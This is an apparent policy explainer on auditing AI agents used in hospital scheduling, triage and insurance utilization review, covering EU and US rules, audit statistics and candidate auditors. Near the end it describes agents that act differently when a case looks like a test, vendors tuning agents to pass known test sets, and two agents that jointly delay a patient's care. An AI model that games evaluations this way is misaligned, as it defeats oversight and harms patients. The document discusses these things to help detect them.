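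The EU's AI Act regulates software according to its use, whether or not it is a medical device. It lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the data they use, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Their technical documentation must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", and regulators can demand to see it. No general US rule requires this for hospital software.

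These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an EU amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The later date may therefore apply to a triage model inside a medical device. Systems on the market before the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

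The Act does not list hospital scheduling or bed management as high-risk. It does list software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and software that private health insurers use to set prices and assess risk. The insurance category may not cover an insurer's decision to refuse a particular treatment.

### Three decisions compared

The table shows the position after the model cards end on December 28. It describes US law except where it mentions the EU.

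| Decision | Is the objective disclosed? | Is any clinical limit binding? | Who can inspect the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and beds | Only if the hospital's contract requires it | No general federal limit on how long software can make a patient wait | The hospital, if its contract allows, and civil rights investigators |
| Emergency triage | No general duty. In the EU, developers must document it for regulators from December 2027 or August 2028 | The hospital must examine and stabilize emergency patients, but no federal rule sets a maximum wait | Medicare's inspectors can investigate the hospital, and the FDA can review the tool if it is a device |
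| Utilization review | Rarely. WISeR is an exception, because CMS publishes its payment formula | Medicare Advantage denials must rest on the patient's own circumstances, and some states require a clinician to decide | CMS for Medicare Advantage, state regulators for plans under state law, and the Department of Labor for self-insured plans |

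## How could a regulator find out what an agent is optimizing?

A regulator could ask the company, but even an honest answer may be incomplete. A hospital's purchasing team may know that its discharge agent "supports patient flow" without knowing that the vendor trained it to shorten stays. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* notes that there is still little concrete evidence of how much insurers use AI or how well it works. An audit should therefore start with the company's documents, then test the system's decisions, and finally measure what happened to patients.

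### Reading the objective wherever it sits

An auditor who inspects only the code can miss the objective, because people can set it in at least five places.

| Where the objective sits | What the auditor should request | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The exact outcome developers trained the model to predict | Total medical cost, in a tool meant to find the sickest patients |
| Formula | Every weight and limit, and what the program does when no plan meets the limits | An hour of overtime that counts for more than an hour of a patient's wait |
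| Prompt | Every version of the instructions, including any text the vendor adds | A line about keeping stays below the regional average |
| Staff targets | Performance reviews, bonus plans and managers' emails | A goal of matching predicted lengths of stay |
| Vendor pay | The contract and the invoices | A fee for each denial |

An agent's written instructions can conflict with the measure its vendor used to choose them. Suppose an insurer's agent is instructed to put the patient's needs first, but the vendor earns 10% of what the insurer saves. The vendor tries ten versions of the prompt and keeps the one that leads to the lowest spending. The vendor may have picked the version most likely to refuse care, even though no written instruction calls for that. The auditor should therefore ask which figures the vendor compared when choosing between versions, and see the results for the versions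 it rejected.

### Comparing patients with equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed Impact Pro's use of cost as its training label by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. A regulator can do this with any risk score by dividing patients into narrow score bands and comparing the health of different groups within each band. The measure of health should differ from the label and depend as little as possible on how much care people receive, so laboratory results are usually better than a count of diagnoses.

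The same comparison can show whether money affects a score. Suppose a discharge model gives two groups of heart-failure patients the same readiness score, and the hospital receives a flat payment for one group and a daily payment for the other. If the flat-payment patients are consistently sicker on the day they leave, the model overstates their readiness. It may have learned this from past discharges that the hospital rushed.

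If a scheduling agent doesn't produce a score, the auditor can compare groups of patients whom the agent made wait equally long and check whether one group was sicker.

### Test cases that differ in one fact

An auditor can also give the agent pairs of invented patients who differ only in what their care costs or who pays for it. For example, a woman with heart failure might need a nursing facility that costs $400 a day in one version of her request and $700 in the other.

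Suppose the auditor runs 500 such pairs and the agent decides the two versions differently in 40 of them. In 34 of those 40, it approves the cheap version and refuses the expensive one. Some differences may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, but those should go in each direction about equally often. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 would occur by chance alone less than once in 100,000 audits.

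A difference in treatment isn't always a fault, because an agent with a cost objective is meant to choose the cheaper of two equally effective treatments. Clinicians should therefore agree in advance which test patients need the care they request, whatever it costs. They should also check that each altered chart is still believable, since a healthy 40-year-old in a Medicare Advantage plan would look odd.

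### The saving at which the system accepts a worse outcome

An auditor can infer a penalty weight that nobody wrote down from an agent's past decisions. The auditor collects decisions in which a cheaper plan was available but would have made one additional urgent patient late, then sorts them by how much the cheaper plan would have saved.

| Saving from the cheaper plan | Decisions | Times the agent chose it | Share |
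|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| $1,000 to $1,999 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| $2,000 to $2,999 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| $3,000 to $3,999 | 100 | 88 | 88% |

This agent behaves as if avoiding one late patient were worth about $2,500. Statisticians can estimate the figure more precisely by fitting a formula to all the decisions:

log-odds of choosing the cheaper plan = b × saving − c × extra late patients

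The log-odds are zero when the agent is equally likely to choose either plan. If one plan has one more late patient than the other, that happens at a saving of c / b, which is the implied price.

If the agent had a hard constraint that worked, the share would be zero in every row. If it chose the cheaper plan about 3% of the time regardless of the saving, it would probably be making mistakes unrelated to money. A share that rises with the saving suggests that the agent is accepting lateness to save money.

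This method works only if the log includes the plans the agent rejected and the cost figures it had at the time. The method also can't show what the agent would do for a larger saving than any in the records. Even if the agent never chose the cheaper plan in the 100 decisions with the largest savings, it could still have a nearly 4% chance of choosing it in such decisions. A regulator can fill this gap with test cases that offer very large savings.

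For an insurer, the auditor can take requests that independent physicians consider necessary and check whether the denial rate rises with the price. Suppose the agent refuses 5% of necessary $500 tests and 20% of necessary $16,000 nursing facility stays. The insurer might reply that expensive cases are more complicated, so reviewers make more mistakes. But honest mistakes should also include more approvals of unnecessary stays. If only wrong denials rise with the price, the insurer's explanation is much less convincing.

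### Replaying the log

The auditor can check the agent's past actions against the written limits, using a separate program that relies only on records the agent can't edit.

The replay has to follow each patient, not just each booking. Suppose a clinic's agent moved 50,000 urgent visits in a year. An auditor who checked each move on its own would find 60 that broke the limit (0.1%). After linking canceled visits to the bookings that replaced them, the auditor would find 900 (1.8%). The same approach can find requests that an insurer's agent returned as incomplete just before a deadline.

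An agent can make a poor choice without breaking a rule, and there may be several good ways to handle a case. For these situations, *Agentic AI*, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends auditing the steps of the agent's plan against expert review or a set of acceptable plans. CHAI develops guidance with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Its framework covers agents that schedule visits by phone, among others, and emphasizes clear rules for when an agent must pass an urgent call to a person.

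### Why denials nobody appealed need a random sample

Appeals give a distorted picture of an insurer's mistakes because patients and hospitals choose which denials to contest. The best example of how to avoid this is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which examined a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organizations had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed.

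Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked 247 prior authorization denials. When a case depended on medical necessity, a physician read the records. If that physician was unsure or thought the patient needed the care, a panel of three physicians discussed the case. The investigators counted the care as necessary only if the panel agreed that it was.

An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is 1,631 requests in one week, or about 85,000 a year at the same rate. About four in five of the denials that were wrong by this standard still stood after three months, and the reversed ones made up only 2.8% of all denials. Yet the insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed.

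An auditor who counted only those reversals would have underestimated the error rate, at 2.8%. Relying on appeals would have led to an overestimate, because insurers had overturned about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed from 2014 to 2016.

One of the wrong denials involved a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a $112 walker. The insurer refused to cover it because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a restriction that wasn't in Medicare's rules. Another patient, a 68-year-old with heart failure, lung disease and a broken thigh bone, developed pneumonia after surgery. The insurer refused to cover a stay in a rehabilitation hospital and had not reversed the decision three months later.

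The 13.3% is probably a little low, because one physician could confirm a denial but it took three to find it wrong. However, some of the denials counted as wrong may have been allowed, because some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria and CMS's guidance was too vague for the investigators to tell whether this was permitted. In the insurers' favor, about 87% of the denials did not conflict with Medicare's rules. Insurers denied about 5% of all requests, so roughly 0.7% of requests ended in a wrong denial.

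### How many cases to check

If an auditor checks n randomly chosen denials and finds that a share p are wrong, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 13% of a sample of 400 cases are wrong, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 9.7% and 16.3%. Halving the margin would take a sample of 1,600.

The formula gives a margin of 4.2 points for the inspector general's 247 cases, but the published range, 8.9% to 19.3%, is wider. The investigators took only 50 cases from the two largest insurers and 120 from the nine smallest, to avoid burdening those with the most denials. Each case from the two largest therefore represented about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for the nine smallest, so a few cases had a large influence on the result. With 400 cases chosen this way, the margin would be about four points.

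A national sample also can't identify the worst insurers. If it includes only 50 cases from one company, the margin of error for that company is about nine percentage points. HHS OIG reports that insurers' overturn rates for appealed rehabilitation hospital denials ranged from 14% to 86% in 2024, so a regulator has good reason to draw a separate sample of 400 cases from each large insurer.

The auditor should also sample approvals, since an agent that approved everything would make no wrong denials. If the physicians receive approved and denied requests mixed together, without the insurer's decisions, they can't defer to those decisions.

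### Measuring what happened to patients

Suppose 24 hospitals plan to install the same discharge agent. A regulator could have them start in four groups of six, three months apart, and draw lots for the order. Until the last group starts, the hospitals still waiting show what would have happened without the agent:

effect = change where the agent has started − change where it hasn't

If the average delay for patients who are fit to leave falls from 20 hours to 14 in hospitals with the agent, and from 20 to 18 in the others, the agent probably cut the delay by four hours, not six. Choosing the first hospitals by lottery matters because hospitals that volunteer to go first may already be improving.

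The number of patients needed depends on the outcome. The last column assumes that each hospital discharges 400 heart-failure patients a year and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients with the agent, and the same number without | Hospitals needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in leaving, typically varying by 30 hours | 4 hours | 880 | 5 |
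| Return to any hospital within 30 days | From 20% to 21% | 25,600 | 128 |
| Death within 30 days | From 7% to 7.25% | 166,000 | 830 |

Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so a real study would probably need more than 24 hospitals. A study of 24 could show whether the agent reduces delays but not whether it slightly increases deaths, so a regulator who relied on it alone would miss such an increase.

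CMS is well placed to pool the data, since researchers have already used Medicare's records to track deaths after millions of hospital stays. It would also need a short notice from each hospital saying which agent it uses and since what date. The analysis should count patients who return and are kept under observation, as well as those who are readmitted.

### What people have already done

Most of these steps have a precedent, but few regulators have used them on a working system.

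| Step | Done so far | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the objective | A court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's purpose and on how it rewarded staff | Routine collection from hospitals and insurers |
| Compare health at equal scores | Obermeyer and colleagues did this at one hospital, and the developer repeated it on national data | Regular checks by a regulator |
| Use matched test cases | Boresta and colleagues gave AI agents altered descriptions of clinics | Tests of a working hospital's or insurer's agent |
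| Estimate the price of a worse outcome | None of the cases described earlier | The whole step |
| Replay logs | Researchers have checked agents' simulated work against written rules | Replays of a working hospital's logs |
| Sample denials at random | The inspector general did this for denials from 2019 | A regular error rate for each insurer |
| Stagger the introduction | Researchers compared the WISeR states with the rest of the country, though all six started on the same day | A random starting order for hospital agents |

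### Agents that change, and agents that work together

An audit applies only to the version tested. If a vendor updates an agent every six weeks and an audit takes six months, the agent will have changed about four times before the results appear. The auditor should keep a fixed set of test cases, and the hospital should rerun them after each change to the model, prompt or tools. Part of the set should stay secret, or the vendor could tune the agent to pass.

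An agent may also behave differently when a case looks like a test, for example because the patient's records go back only a few days. The auditor can check for this by comparing the agent's decisions on test cases with its decisions on similar live ones. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of 400 test requests, but physicians find that it wrongly refused 12% of 400 similar live requests, the test results are not a reliable guide to its normal work, because chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

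People can behave differently under inspection too. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 review, some insurers noticed their errors while preparing files for the investigators and reversed the denials. The office left those reversals out of its estimates because they might never have happened without the review.

Agents that each pass an audit can still harm a patient together. Suppose a hospital's agent requests a nursing facility stay, and the insurer's agent returns the request within an hour because a note is missing. The hospital's agent resubmits it an hour later, and the insurer's agent finds something else missing. Both agents have excellent response times, but after five days the patient is still in the hospital. To catch this, the auditor has to measure the time from the first request until the patient gets the care.

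Methods for finding out what an agent is optimizing are still immature. One version of CHAI's testing framework for agents listed 17 metrics for how agents use tools but none for how they hand work to each other, and marked 32 gaps in all. Another version covers ten areas of risk instead of six.

An auditor can do little of this without good records. For each decision, the hospital or insurer should keep:

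- the version of the model, the prompt and the rules
- the facts the agent used, and where it got them
- the options it considered, with their estimated costs
- any action that a check blocked
- who approved the decision, and how long that person spent on it

They should keep these records for years, since harm can emerge slowly and lawsuits such as the PxDx case take a long time.

### Who should carry out the audit?

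No single body has the access, skills and independence for the whole job.

| Auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | Can demand files from Medicare Advantage plans and link them to Medicare's own records | Is running WISeR, which pays reviewers from savings |
| HHS inspector general | Independent of CMS, and has done this kind of review | Works through occasional studies, and took until April 2022 to report on denials from June 2019 |
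| State insurance department | Can examine insurers under state law | Has little power over Medicare Advantage or self-insured plans |
| State health department | Inspects hospitals | May have nobody who can test software |
| Accreditor | Knows how hospitals work | Can't require every hospital to take part |
| Independent firm | Can hire technical specialists | May depend on fees from the companies it audits |

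CMS could make the quickest improvement by measuring how often Medicare Advantage organizations' denials are wrong. It already audits some of these organizations each year and checks a sample of their denials, but the inspector general noted in 2022 that CMS did not calculate an error rate from them. The same audits would produce one if CMS drew enough of the cases at random. The inspector general also suggested targeting services with a history of wrong denials, which would find more mistakes, but CMS would still need the random cases to estimate how common mistakes are. CMS agreed that year to update its audit methods but didn't say whether it would target those services.

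A state health department could hire an independent firm to audit hospital agents and charge hospitals for the cost. The department should choose the firm, because a firm that depends on a hospital for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits for AI, though lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' work and its pitfalls. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports a survey that found many new state AI leaders lack staff, money and authority.

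State insurance regulators have made the most progress. In March 2026, 12 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool from their national association, the NAIC. The tool is meant to help insurers explain how they govern AI and help regulators understand how insurers use it, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). States are using it when they examine insurers' finances and conduct (NAIC, 2026).

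Under the pilot's timetable (NAIC, 2026), regulators were to consider adopting a revised version of the tool in November. The tool could show a regulator where to look, but a company's account of its own system can't replace a sample of the system's decisions.

### What accreditation covers

The main scheme for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission, a private organization that accredits hospitals. It covers scheduling and prior authorization as well as clinical tools. Its seven elements include a governance structure, continued monitoring, checks for bias and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and what its known limitations are, and vendors should tell hospitals about updates that might call for a new check.

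None of the seven elements is about what a tool is built or paid to optimize. The guidance also says hospitals should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks", which they can check periodically. A hospital could classify a scheduling agent as administrative, even though the agent decides how long a patient with heart failure waits. But the guidance tells hospitals to consider what could go wrong if a tool performs poorly, and a careful hospital would use that question to justify more frequent checks.

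Hospitals report safety problems voluntarily and anonymously. The Joint Commission and CHAI favor this because mandatory reporting might discourage innovation, and people may well be more open when they don't fear punishment. But a regulator can't use voluntary reports to calculate how often a product causes harm, for much the same reason that appeals don't reveal an insurer's error rate.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate based on this work. It covers how an organization manages AI, not individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced that it was the first health network to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). A certified hospital could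 still run an agent with a bad objective, though its staff would be better prepared to notice.

The guidance is voluntary, but it may still matter in court. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, notes that courts judge doctors and hospitals by a standard of reasonable care, which guidance from reputable organizations can help define.

CHAI has also published metrics for particular uses. For prior authorization software, the first metric its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends is a shorter time to a decision. Patients benefit from faster decisions, but a wrong denial can also be fast, so a regulator should read this figure alongside an error rate. For agents, CHAI describes its benchmark values as reference points, not pass marks. That is sensible because hospitals have different patients, but a regulator must still decide what counts as failing.

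### Secrecy, cost and gaming

If vendors object that an audit would expose trade secrets, a regulator can still carry out most of the steps without source code. An auditor can compare patients with equal scores, run test cases and replay logs without knowing how the model works inside. Labels, prompts and contracts are more sensitive, but a regulator can read them in confidence and publish only its findings. The states in the insurance pilot plan to use their examination powers to keep companies' answers confidential, according to Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026).

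Too much secrecy is also a problem because it makes agents harder to evaluate. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* explains that companies' own evaluations and safety tests were largely inaccessible when CHAI reviewed the evidence on agents. CHAI therefore focused on identifying risks and did not draw firm conclusions about performance.

The insurance industry has resisted even the questionnaire stage. Trade groups have heavily criticized the state regulators' tool, Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Companies that operate in many states can fairly complain if each regulator asks for the same information in a different form, and a shared tool should reduce that burden. Regulators have since widened the pilot to cover machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

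Auditing a large insurer costs little compared with the money the insurer receives. If each case takes $300 of experts' time, checking 400 denials costs $120,000. A Medicare Advantage insurer with a million members receives about $16 billion a year. The same audit could be too expensive for a rural hospital with one scheduling agent. For that hospital, the regulator could test the vendor's product once for all the vendor's customers, then check only the local settings and replay the local log.

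Companies could also learn to satisfy the auditor without treating patients better. If the auditor samples only denials, an insurer can return doubtful requests as incomplete or leave them unanswered until the doctor gives up. The auditor should therefore sample from all requests, including those the doctor withdrew, and follow each one from when it first arrived. The inspector general also made gaming harder by asking insurers in September for files on decisions they had made in June. By September, it was too late to make those decisions more carefully.
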